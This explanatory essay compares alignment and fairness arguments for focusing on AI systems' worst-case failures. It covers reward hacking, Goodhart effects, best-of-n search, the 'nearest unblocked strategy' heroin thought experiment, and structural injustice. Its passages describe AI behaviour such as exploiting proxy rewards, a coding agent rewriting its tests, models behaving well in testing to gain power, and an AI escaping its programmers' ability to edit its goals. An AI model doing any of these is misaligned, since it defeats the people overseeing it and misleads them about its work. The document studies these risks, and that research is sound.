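# Optimization Pressure and Structural Disadvantage as Reasons to Focus on Worst Cases

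## Two reasons for attending to worst cases

Researchers usually start evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system with an average, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly or the mean rating people give its replies, but many think an average is not enough. Worst-case focus means giving a system's most serious failures more attention than their effect on its average performance would suggest. Researchers in two communities that mostly work separately defend this practice. Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what people actually want, base their case on how developers train these systems. Fairness researchers study how the errors and harms of AI systems fall on different social groups, and they point to the people who bear the failures.

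### What an average leaves out

An accuracy figure for a whole sample is an average weighted by group size, so the largest groups dominate it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes this point about AI-simulated survey respondents. In *CIFA* (2026), an audit of software that classifies photographs of faces, one standard network reached 92.34% accuracy overall on a public photo collection and 65.91% on its worst subgroup. If that subgroup supplied 2% of the photographs, raising its accuracy to the average for the rest would lift the overall figure by about half a percentage point, which a developer comparing two versions of the software could easily mistake for noise.

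A failure can also be too rare to show up in a test. If a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions once per million requests, a test of 10,000 requests will contain 0.01 such failures on average, so the testers will almost certainly see none. A billion requests from the public will contain about a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still fail in deployment.

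Average-case evaluation estimates $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)]$, the expected loss $L(x)$ when inputs $x$ arrive with the frequencies $D$ of ordinary use. Worst-case evaluation looks for a maximum, either over inputs or over groups, and the two are easy to confuse. The maximum over inputs, $\max_x L(x)$, ignores frequency, so an input counts in full even if nobody has typed it yet. The maximum over groups, $\max_g \mathbb{E}[L(x) \mid g]$, averages the loss within each group $g$ and takes the worst case only across groups. Alignment researchers tend to use "worst case" for inputs and fairness researchers for groups, so they can be looking for different things when they use the same term.

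### Training as a search

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a score and running an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the system in whatever direction raises that score, rather than by writing out the system's behavior line by line. The training algorithm is therefore an optimizer, a process that searches among options and keeps those that score highest.

Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that matters most here. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds, the algorithm makes the rewarded choices more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold.

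No instrument can measure whether an essay is helpful, so developers build a substitute. In the method used to train the first version of ChatGPT, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers fit the reward model so that $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ matches the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as.

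The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every common way of building a proxy loses information, including human ratings, ratings by another AI model, and automatic checks such as software tests. For instance, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and a fabricated one that reach the same answer. An exploit is a behavior that scores well on the proxy but fails its intended purpose, and reward hacking means learning or using exploits because they earn reward. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than plain ones, and repeating rare scraps of text that happen to raise the score.

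How much damage a flawed proxy does depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard the optimizer searches. One simple way to increase the pressure is to have a system draft more answers before it keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert writes that when training applies too much pressure, the proxy and real quality typically rise together at first, then the proxy keeps rising while quality peaks and declines. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right target. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a score stops being a reliable guide to quality once people or algorithms try to raise it.

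Training raises the expected score over all the training prompts, which is also an average, so a small subgroup that hardly changes an accuracy figure will usually hardly change the training score either.

### Comparing errors between groups

A system that sorts people into yes and no can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes that should have been a no, and the false positive rate is the share of true noes that come out as yes. A false negative is a no that should have been a yes, with a rate to match. In a University of Washington lesson on fairness, the example of a false positive is an applicant whom a model would admit although the historical record says "deny". (So the "truth" in that example is the college's own past decisions. If those were unjust, a model could make no errors at all and still repeat them.)

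Auditors compute these rates separately for each group, and a difference between groups is a disparity. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a higher false positive rate as disproportionate false alarms for the affected group. In a police search, a false alarm puts the wrong person on a list of suspects. The UK Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers independent tests of the face-search algorithm on the Police National Database, which British forces use to share intelligence. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the testers found that at a lower setting the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects combines a rate of 0.4% for Black men with one of 9.9% for Black women.

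The similarity threshold matters because face recognition software declares a match whenever two pictures pass it, and a looser threshold lets through more false matches. *FRTE Demographics*, a comparison of many such algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency, fixes one threshold per algorithm before comparing people by sex, age and region of birth.

A disparity is evidence that a model is unfair, but weaker evidence than it looks. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict as well as the data allow for every group and still have unequal error rates, because the groups differ. For example, a clinic's model might flag every patient with high-risk signs and nobody else. In both of the clinic's patient groups, 80% of patients with high-risk signs and 20% of patients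 with low-risk signs are ill. The groups differ only in the share of patients who have high-risk signs.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk signs (flagged) | 400 ill, 100 well | 160 ill, 40 well |
| Low-risk signs (not flagged) | 100 ill, 400 well | 160 ill, 640 well |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

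The model treats the same signs in the same way and is equally accurate for both groups, yet it misses a fifth of the ill people in group A and half of those in group B. Fairness researchers would say it satisfies calibration, because a given risk estimate means the same chance of illness in every group. They would also say it violates equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups. To equalize the rates, the clinic would have to treat patients with the same signs differently. Whether it should do so is a separate question, as is why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues note that unequal exposure to social and structural conditions can produce such differences in health.

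### The two justifications, briefly

The argument from optimization pressure is that an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest on its proxy, so a strong search is likely to find flaws that ordinary use would almost never reach. Patching one exploit does not solve the problem, because the optimizer can move on to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar behavior that the patch does not cover. People who work on alignment and AI safety typically give this argument. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) states bluntly that the more capable a system is, the better it is at finding rare worst-case failures that a weaker system would miss.

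The argument from structural disadvantage is that failures tend to fall on groups that history and present institutions have already left with less power, fewer resources or less protection, a condition that the philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural injustice. A failure of the same size does more harm to these groups, or goes unnoticed for longer, so its share of the average understates how much it matters. This argument typically comes from fairness researchers and others in AI ethics. Silva and Oduro (2026) make a strong version of it in *Whose Safety?*, holding that racism against Black people is already catastrophic, and that anyone who defines safety without it is deciding whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias.

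Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers often trace it to social and technical systems that encode and extend historical inequities. The two literatures also differ in topic. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) places tampering with an agent's reward signal almost wholly in safety, and research done together with the people affected in ethics.

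These are tendencies, and the labels are in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a project AI safety research. Some people reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would extend it to any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include much of the work on bias.

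Neither community keeps to one method. Many safety researchers care about frequencies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how probable extreme behavior is, such as replies that run on far too long, under a fixed distribution of prompts. They write this tiny probability as a product of larger ones: how often a reply passes a moderate length, how often a reply that long passes a greater length, and so on up to the extreme. They contrast this with red teaming, in which testers attack a model, and which shows where and how the model fails but not how often. Jones and colleagues likewise forecast rare behaviors across up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested.

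Some fairness researchers search for failures much as an adversary would. Pfohl and colleagues mention research on training models to maximize performance on the worst-off subgroup. The audit in *CIFA* searches for hidden subgroups, as does *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), which examines a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the subgroups the search found, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across the groupings already in the patients' records. Part of the wider range may come from the clinic problem above, since the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% in one discovered subgroup to 61% in another. It is also unclear whether researchers should be looking for such subgroups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends instead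 that researchers define subgroups beforehand, based on the decision at stake rather than the data.

### Why the reason matters

Even if people in both communities agree to look at worst cases, their reasons matter because they determine how to answer a critic who calls a failure far-fetched. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on an alignment forum, separates several reasons for assuming the worst, including that something is optimizing against you, that most of the available options are bad, and that a solution to the hardest version of a problem will also work on easier ones. If an optimizer is selecting for strange actions, the strangeness of an action is no reason to dismiss it. If nothing is selecting for them, the two sides should argue about the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs when nothing is searching for it.

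The same goes for ordinary engineering decisions. Suppose an insurer has a chatbot that settles small claims. Testers find that a meaningless string of characters makes the chatbot approve any claim, though no customer has ever typed it. They also find that the chatbot wrongly refuses claims in halting English twice as often as other claims. Two engineers agree that the release should wait.

The engineer who worries about optimization pressure will focus on the string, because claimants who trade tricks might find it, and so might another round of training that rewards approvals. She has no special reason to care about the wrongful refusals beyond how often they happen, unless something is pushing them up, such as a training score that counts every unpaid claim as a saving. Her colleague, who worries about structural disadvantage, starts with the refusals and may have little interest in the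 string. He wants to know who the refused claimants are, what a lost payment does to them and whether they are likely to complain.

They will also ask for different evidence. A log of a million ordinary claims in which the string never appears does little to reassure her, because nobody was searching for it. She would rather know how hard the testers tried and whether a harder search turns up more. The log is valuable to him as long as someone can link it to the claimants' circumstances and to what happened after each refusal.

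They will also stop at different points. She can stop when a search stronger than any the chatbot will meet in use finds nothing, or when nothing is left that would do the searching. He might stop when the gap in wrongful refusals closes. But he might continue if the claimants with halting English still have no practical way to appeal, because each error would then harm them more, even at equal error rates.

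## The argument from optimization pressure

The engineer who worried about the meaningless string assumed that a strong search finds rare flaws and that a patch only moves the problem. Alignment researchers have argued for both claims. The argument about patches comes first here because it has a standard example and a clear list of conditions.

### Patches and their neighbors

*Nearest unblocked strategy* is an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to write. It starts with an imaginary AI whose only goal is human happiness, defined as a property of people's brains. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are pleased and give it more computing power, and it then understands the world well enough to consider giving people heroin, which scores very well by that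 definition of happiness.

The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the government's list, and it starts planning research into a drug that is not on the list. They penalize forcing psychoactive drugs on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. But it keeps getting smarter, until the programmers can no longer edit its goal against its will. Then it finds a way to alter human brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

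In symbols, let $\Pi_i$ be the set of options the AI can think of in round $i$, and $U_i$ the score it gives them. It chooses

$$X_i = \arg\max_{x \in \Pi_i} U_i(x).$$

The programmers dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty $P_i$, which is −100 for the options it covers and 0 for all others. The new score is $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. The highest-scoring option the AI currently has may now be acceptable. Then the set of options grows to $\Pi_{i+1}$, and the new maximum $X_{i+1}$ is an option much like $X_i$ that the penalty doesn't cover.

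This can happen without the AI resenting the penalty, because the penalty lowers scores only inside the region it covers. An option just outside that region still has most of the features that made heroin score well. The quiet spells in the story are deceptive because the AI behaves well after a patch only for as long as it lacks better-scoring options. The programmers cannot tell from its behavior alone whether they have excluded the bad options or only those within its current reach.

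An instruction to make people happy without doing anything bad depends entirely on the meaning of "bad". The article compares "bad" to "poisonous", a single word for a very irregular set of molecules. People find such words simple because they already have the concept, but a list of forbidden examples is unlikely to convey it to an AI. The article therefore recommends that designers approve particular kinds of strategy in advance, rather than list the bad ones and allow everything else.

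The argument has three preconditions. The system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that will find similar options when its first choice is blocked. A help line that plays one of fifty recorded answers does not meet this condition, because if someone deletes an answer, it cannot compose a similar one. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant neighbors. Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough. If a designer forbids a program to play in the center, she can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost exactly like the center.

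Finally, the designers must lack an exact specification of what they value. Chess is too complex for anyone to list all the good moves, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so however hard a program searches, its designers won't need an endless series of patches to specify what winning means. By contrast, the article describes a hypothetical early chess program that plays badly and, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

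The insurer's chatbot meets the conditions if its developers keep training it to raise a flawed score. No one could check every possible string, and "a claim that deserves payment" has no exact definition.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has defended patching. In a debate that Pace (2019) quotes in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he said that designers would have to be rather incompetent to have no way of adding terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behavior appears. Pace replies that anyone who patches one flaw and then relaxes implicitly assumes that no powerful search will look for similar ones. In his analogy, prison staff start watching office block 17, where inmates had planned to dig a tunnel, so the inmates dig in block 18 instead.

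LeCun's answer is good enough for flaws that appear early and do limited harm. The heroin story gets from endless patching to catastrophe only if some flaw first appears after the programmers have lost the ability to correct the system. The Arbital article concedes that the story might not end fatally if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting them edit its goals. Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave like the AI in the story. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models may cheat more severely when blocked from easier paths.

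### How a rare flaw becomes a likely one

Keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates, the simplest kind of search in common use, is called best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose a share $p$ of the candidates it might produce are exploits, and every exploit outscores every good candidate. The winner is then an exploit whenever the sample contains at least one. A single candidate avoids being an exploit with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

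$$\Pr(\text{the winner is an exploit}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For an exploit that makes up one candidate in a million, the numbers are as follows.

| Candidates compared | Exploits expected among them | Chance that the winner is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The base rate is one in a million in every row. A tester who looked at unselected outputs could measure that rate exactly and still misjudge the system that picks the best of ten million outputs.

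Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, makes the same point with random numbers from a standard bell curve. A single draw exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 tries, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does. His other example shows the effect of a small mistake in the target. It draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the one kept is near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 the rest. With ten thousand, it is practically always near 1, but if the target is 0.501 instead, it is practically always near 0. An error of 0.002 therefore hardly matters when choosing among ten numbers but reverses the result when choosing among ten thousand. Garrabrant stresses that any optimization has this effect, whether or not anything is hostile.

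The formula assumes that the draws are independent, that $p$ stays fixed and above zero, that the system always takes the top score, and that nothing checks the winner afterward. Its most fragile assumption is that exploits outscore everything else. A search amplifies only the flaws that score well, so if being an exploit has no bearing on the score, the winner is an exploit with probability $p$ however many candidates the system compares.

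The risk also depends on what other high-scoring candidates exist. Suppose one candidate in a million is an exploit, and another one in a million is so good that it outscores even the exploits. The winner is then an exploit only when the sample contains an exploit and no excellent candidate. If $s$ is the share of excellent candidates, the probability of this is $(1-s)^n-(1-s-p)^n$. It peaks at 25%, at around 700,000 candidates, and falls to about 0.005% at ten million, so in this case a moderate search is riskier than a very strong one.

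In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under technical conditions that cover best-of-$n$, the expected true quality of the winner changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. It can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable, which is a little strong, since their theorem also permits steady improvement. But according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the pattern that Lambert describes in training is also common when language models use best-of-$n$.

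*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robotics experiment in which the researchers created the flaws on purpose. A model controlling a simulated robot arm proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A verifier then predicted what each would do and scored it for progress and safety. In one condition, the researchers added random errors of about 10 centimeters to the verifier's predicted object positions. They then discarded every sequence the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the best task score from the rest. The chosen sequence was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates, rising to 161 with 75.

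The formula also predicts a rise, but a much larger one. If exploits were rare and always won, fifteen times as many candidates would have produced nearly fifteen times as many unsafe choices. Some of the observed rise may have another cause, because the researchers left out cases in which no candidate looked safe, and these are more common with 5 candidates than with 75.

More search also helped slightly overall, despite the faulty verifiers. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier and 75 candidates, the rates were 49.8% and 4.5%. The harm from more search was concentrated in particular tasks. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. However, each of those rates comes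 from ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues chose the task because it showed the effect clearly.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that patterns in economic data tend to break down once officials use them "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they corrupt it. The term "Goodhart's law" now covers several different mechanisms. Garrabrant (2017) distinguishes four in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using the example of height as a proxy for basketball skill.

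The mildest form is regressional Goodhart. A score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the highest score selects for both. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person is probably not as good as the best player, who in the example is only 6′3″. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, about half of a winning score's lead over the average is error. The other half is quality, so Garrabrant still advises choosing the top scorer in this case and expecting some disappointment.

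How large the errors can get determines whether that advice still holds under a very strong search. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If large errors become rare as quickly as they do in a bell curve, the best policies can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is loosened. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones become rare more slowly, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with the first, safer case, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

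In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version. Let $x$ be the proxy and $y$ the true value, both measured from their averages, and suppose they tend to rise together but every possible option satisfies $x^2+y^2 \le r^2$. Among a few options, the one with the highest $x$ will usually have an above-average $y$. Among an enormous number of options, the one with the highest $x$ lies near $(r, 0)$, where the proxy is at its maximum and the true value is only average. Similarly, in the heroin story, happiness worked as a proxy while the AI could only tell jokes and carry garbage, but failed when the AI gained kinds of options that nobody had in mind when choosing the goal.

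Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, such as taking up basketball to grow taller. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example, but a coding agent that rewrote the tests meant to check its program would be one.

The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires another party with its own aims who knows the proxy, such as a hopeful player who lies about his height. Another example would be an AI that behaved well in testing only so that people would give it more power. Keeping the proxy secret can help against human adversaries, but Garrabrant doubts this would work against a superintelligent one.

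*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional error is not really what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection seems right here, because if a score only overestimates quality, people should expect less from the winner but have no reason to think the search has found anything dangerous. The case for focusing on worst cases needs one of the other three mechanisms, or heavy-tailed errors. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) add that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they consider AI an especially critical case.

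### Is anything searching for the flaw?

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris thinks that other AI safety researchers often confuse two situations. In the first, something is optimizing against you. Suppose ten smart people check every plan that a misaligned AI proposes. The AI needs only one harmful plan that they will miss, so their safety depends on whether such a plan exists and whether the AI can find it. Ruling out only some of these plans achieves very little.

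In the other situation, nothing is working against you, but most of the available options are bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that there are more ways for training to produce a deceptive model than a robustly aligned one. They don't claim that the training algorithm is trying to produce a deceptive model. If half of the models it might find were aligned, the chance of a good outcome would be 50%. The risk therefore depends on how common bad models are, and a rare one that training never produces does no harm. Shlegeris admits that he confused the two situations until a few days before he wrote the post.

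Reward hacking falls somewhere between a deliberate attack and a random failure. The training algorithm isn't designed to cause harm, but it doesn't draw models at random either, because it favors those that score well. If a hidden flaw never affects the training score, Shlegeris is right that the chance of ending up with a flawed model depends on how common such models are among those that training could reach. But if the flaw raises the score, training selects for it, and its frequency among untrained or lightly trained models will be a poor guide to that chance.

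Even without an optimizer, unlikely accidents can each be worth worrying about if there are many of them. Shlegeris does not expect a terrorist to join the people labeling an AI's training data and poison it, but he guesses that about a hundred scenarios are as plausible as that one. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%, the same as for a million draws in the table. This is a reason to spread effort across many odd failures, whereas an optimizer would be a reason to expect the particular failures that score well.

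In a comment on the post, Mary Phuong suggested separating when to expect things to go badly from where to spend effort, since someone can work on a bad scenario without thinking it likely. For example, suppose the chance of disaster, $P$, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people do more safety research. A little more research then changes $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $P$ is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore does about 25 times as much good when $P$ is 50%. This gives a researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely reason to prepare for a world somewhat worse than she expects, or somewhat better if she thinks disaster is nearly certain.

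### The dispute over adversarial robustness

Some researchers conclude that an AI system must be adversarially robust, meaning it stays safe even against an intelligent search for inputs or plans that make it fail. They often borrow from the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, who contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with people who have a security mindset and think about how to make them fail. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies this idea to AI. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional tries to convince a philanthropist that building secure software is a separate problem from making computers do what people want.

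Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gives a more specific reason in a passage in the comments on Pace's essay. An attacker can break into a program by chaining together a dozen weaknesses, none of them serious in ordinary use. Soares says that a search through a very large space also produces strange situations, because objectives often reach their maximum at extremes. He is not predicting that AI systems will be attackers.

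Critics inside the alignment field answer that training has no attacker. A defense that stops 99% of new computer attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers learn what gets through. A training method that gives an AI good values 99 times out of 100 does not decay this way, since nothing is studying its failures. Users do attack finished systems, but the critics think this is a different problem. Enough pain or hunger could probably drive anyone to act badly, but rather than infer that everyone has bad values, we look at whether people try to avoid such situations.

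This objection is strong for flaws that don't raise the model's training score, but weaker when the score comes from something that training can fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers alignment methods in which a helper model trains or checks the main one. If the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model does, then training rewards the main model for exploiting it, and the "adversary" can be an algorithm with no intelligence. FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as high for this method, and as low to medium for methods in which the main model imitates examples and for tools that only audit a finished model. Even an audit comes under some optimization pressure if developers abort or adjust training until the model passes.

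FAR.AI also had evidence that being very good on average does not remove the flaws. Its researchers trained an opponent to attack KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go should have been a favorable case for robustness, because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent. The result shows that a deliberate attack could find losing positions, but not how often anything would search for them otherwise.

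In the discussion of Pace's essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepts that security is necessary against a powerful adversarial optimizer but says that people can choose not to build one. He prefers an AI that tries to do what its users want. Training could still produce an adversary by chance, so the failure rate must be very low, but this is less demanding than resisting an intelligent attacker. He also doubts that future systems will ruthlessly pursue one simple goal. Extreme outcomes are good for only a few goals, so a system that is unsure what people want will tend to avoid them.

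Yudkowsky's similar ideal, the non-adversarial principle, is that designers should never build an AI that looks for ways around them, even if they expect it to find none. He compares building such an AI to building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. He and Shah agree on the goal but differ over how hard it is to reach. In Yudkowsky's view, a strong search creates adversaries by accident, and designers need the security mindset to prevent that. Shah hopes that smaller failures will reveal the unexpected paths first. For that to help, the small failures must come early enough for someone to respond, and LeCun's defense of patching depends on the same condition.

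Another objection, made by some alignment researchers, is that sensible agents need not choose plans the way the heroin story assumes. The story assumes that the AI examines every plan it can and takes the one with the highest score, which amounts to looking for plans that fool its own evaluator. A woman planning a holiday compares a few places and picks the one she thinks she will enjoy. She does not look for the brochure that would most inflate her estimate of her enjoyment, and would avoid it if she knew about it. Likewise, an AI that cared about people's welfare, and not about a high reading on its measure of welfare, would have no motive to find errors in the measure.

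Other researchers reply that a planner trained to please an evaluator will learn much about what the evaluator overvalues. If the evaluator consistently scores blue diamonds too high, the planner may learn to seek out blueness, and might paint diamonds blue the first time it sees paint. The defenders answer that an agent that has earned reward only by finding real diamonds has had no reason to develop an interest in paint. Neither side can settle this by argument, because it depends on what a model learns in training. But the objection does not apply to best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning on a reward model, where the search for high scores happens outside the agent's own deliberation, regardless of what the agent cares about.

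Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised a different doubt in the comments on the Arbital article. He agreed that an AI told to maximize something while avoiding a list of bad solutions looks doomed, but he thought reasonable researchers would not build one for that reason. He thought the argument was best read as a case against that whole approach. Yudkowsky replied that advanced agents would probably maximize over a rich space at some point, even in the designs Christiano preferred, where an AI does what its overseer would approve of. Christiano's point limits the argument to systems that maximize a score somewhere. Developers still train models to raise proxy scores, though these scores are more sophisticated than a goal with a list of penalties.

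The search formula also faces a numerical objection. Choosing the best of $n$ samples can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$, because the output must be among the samples to be chosen. Ten thousand samples therefore provide at most $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13$ bits of search, where each bit is one doubling of the probability. An exploit with a base rate of one in a million needs about 20 doublings to become likely. One that occurs once in $10^{30}$ outputs needs about 100 doublings, or about $10^{30}$ samples, which is more than anyone will ever draw. If a model's ordinary outputs are sensible enough to make its worst exploits that rare, best-of-$n$ will not find them.

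The reply is that reinforcement learning changes the base rate. If each round of training doubled the odds of a one-in-a-million exploit, twenty rounds would bring them to about even. Training may not have to find the finished exploit by chance, because it can get there through a series of milder behaviors that each score slightly better than the last. It does need either such a path or at least one chance occurrence of the exploit, since it cannot reward something that never happens. When exploits are common, very little search is enough, as in the robot experiment, where the 75 candidates amount to about six bits.

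## The argument from structural disadvantage

The insurer's other engineer started with the claimants whose halting English made a wrongful refusal twice as likely. He could give at least five reasons why those refusals deserve more attention than their number suggests. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system might have a duty to help change it. The refusals might add a new wrong to an old one. A refusal might harm these claimants more than it harms others, or people who are already badly off might deserve priority even when the harm is the same. And the log might be missing many of the refusals. Writers on AI ethics often treat these reasons as one argument, but each has its own premises, so a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

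### Responsibility without a culprit

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) holds that structural injustice exists when people's combined actions within institutions expose large categories of people to domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or abundance. Unlike a single person's wrongful act or a state's deliberate repression, it can arise from many people pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules.

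Young's book *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, illustrates this with Sandy, a fictional single mother in low-paid work who needs an apartment. High rents, low wages and the expectation that mothers do most of the childcare combine to put her at risk of homelessness, even though no landlord or agent wrongs her. Young accepts that Sandy's own choices played a part, but judges injustice by whether anyone should be in such a position at all.

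People usually assign responsibility by looking for someone whose voluntary act caused the harm, which Young calls the liability model. She would still use it for thugs who beat garment workers and for the managers who hire them. But one American retailer she discusses had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and no shopper could trace a purchase to a particular worker's hardship. Young therefore adds a social connection model, under which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, their benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

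Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies this framework to algorithms, using a loan applicant as her example, and concludes that the usual fairness metrics leave out power and social dynamics. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) also treats AI bias as a structural injustice, one that arises when AI systems interact with other social factors and worsen existing inequalities. The insurer's chatbot could fit this description if, for example, its training examples came mostly from fluent writers and another department closed the telephone line for unrelated reasons. Nobody would have meant to disadvantage anyone, but the engineer can change the chatbot, so on Young's view he would have a duty to help.

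The claim fails if taking part in a process isn't enough to create a duty. In their review *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Barry and Ferracioli object that Young never defines what counts as contributing. They also think she underrates the liability model. If two people each light a fire, and the fires join and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone, both people are liable. They argue that someone is at fault for Sandy's situation too, since politicians chose how much to spend on housing. Because Young's model is mainly forward-looking, people who ignore an injustice for twenty years might owe no more at the end than at the start.

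These objections weaken Young's case for a new kind of responsibility more than they weaken the engineer's duty. Barry and Ferracioli would also hold people liable for helping to sustain unjust rules if they could find out about reforms without much difficulty. The larger problem for worst-case focus is that having a duty to act doesn't settle which failures to address first, so an engineer could accept everything Young says and spend the year fixing small, common errors.

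### Adding to an earlier wrong

Compounding injustice means using the effects of an earlier wrong as the reason for a new disadvantage. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman developed this idea and applied it to data-driven decisions in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2023). An injustice is compounded only when its effects show up in the evidence about the person who suffered it and a decision-maker relies on that evidence to make that person worse off again.

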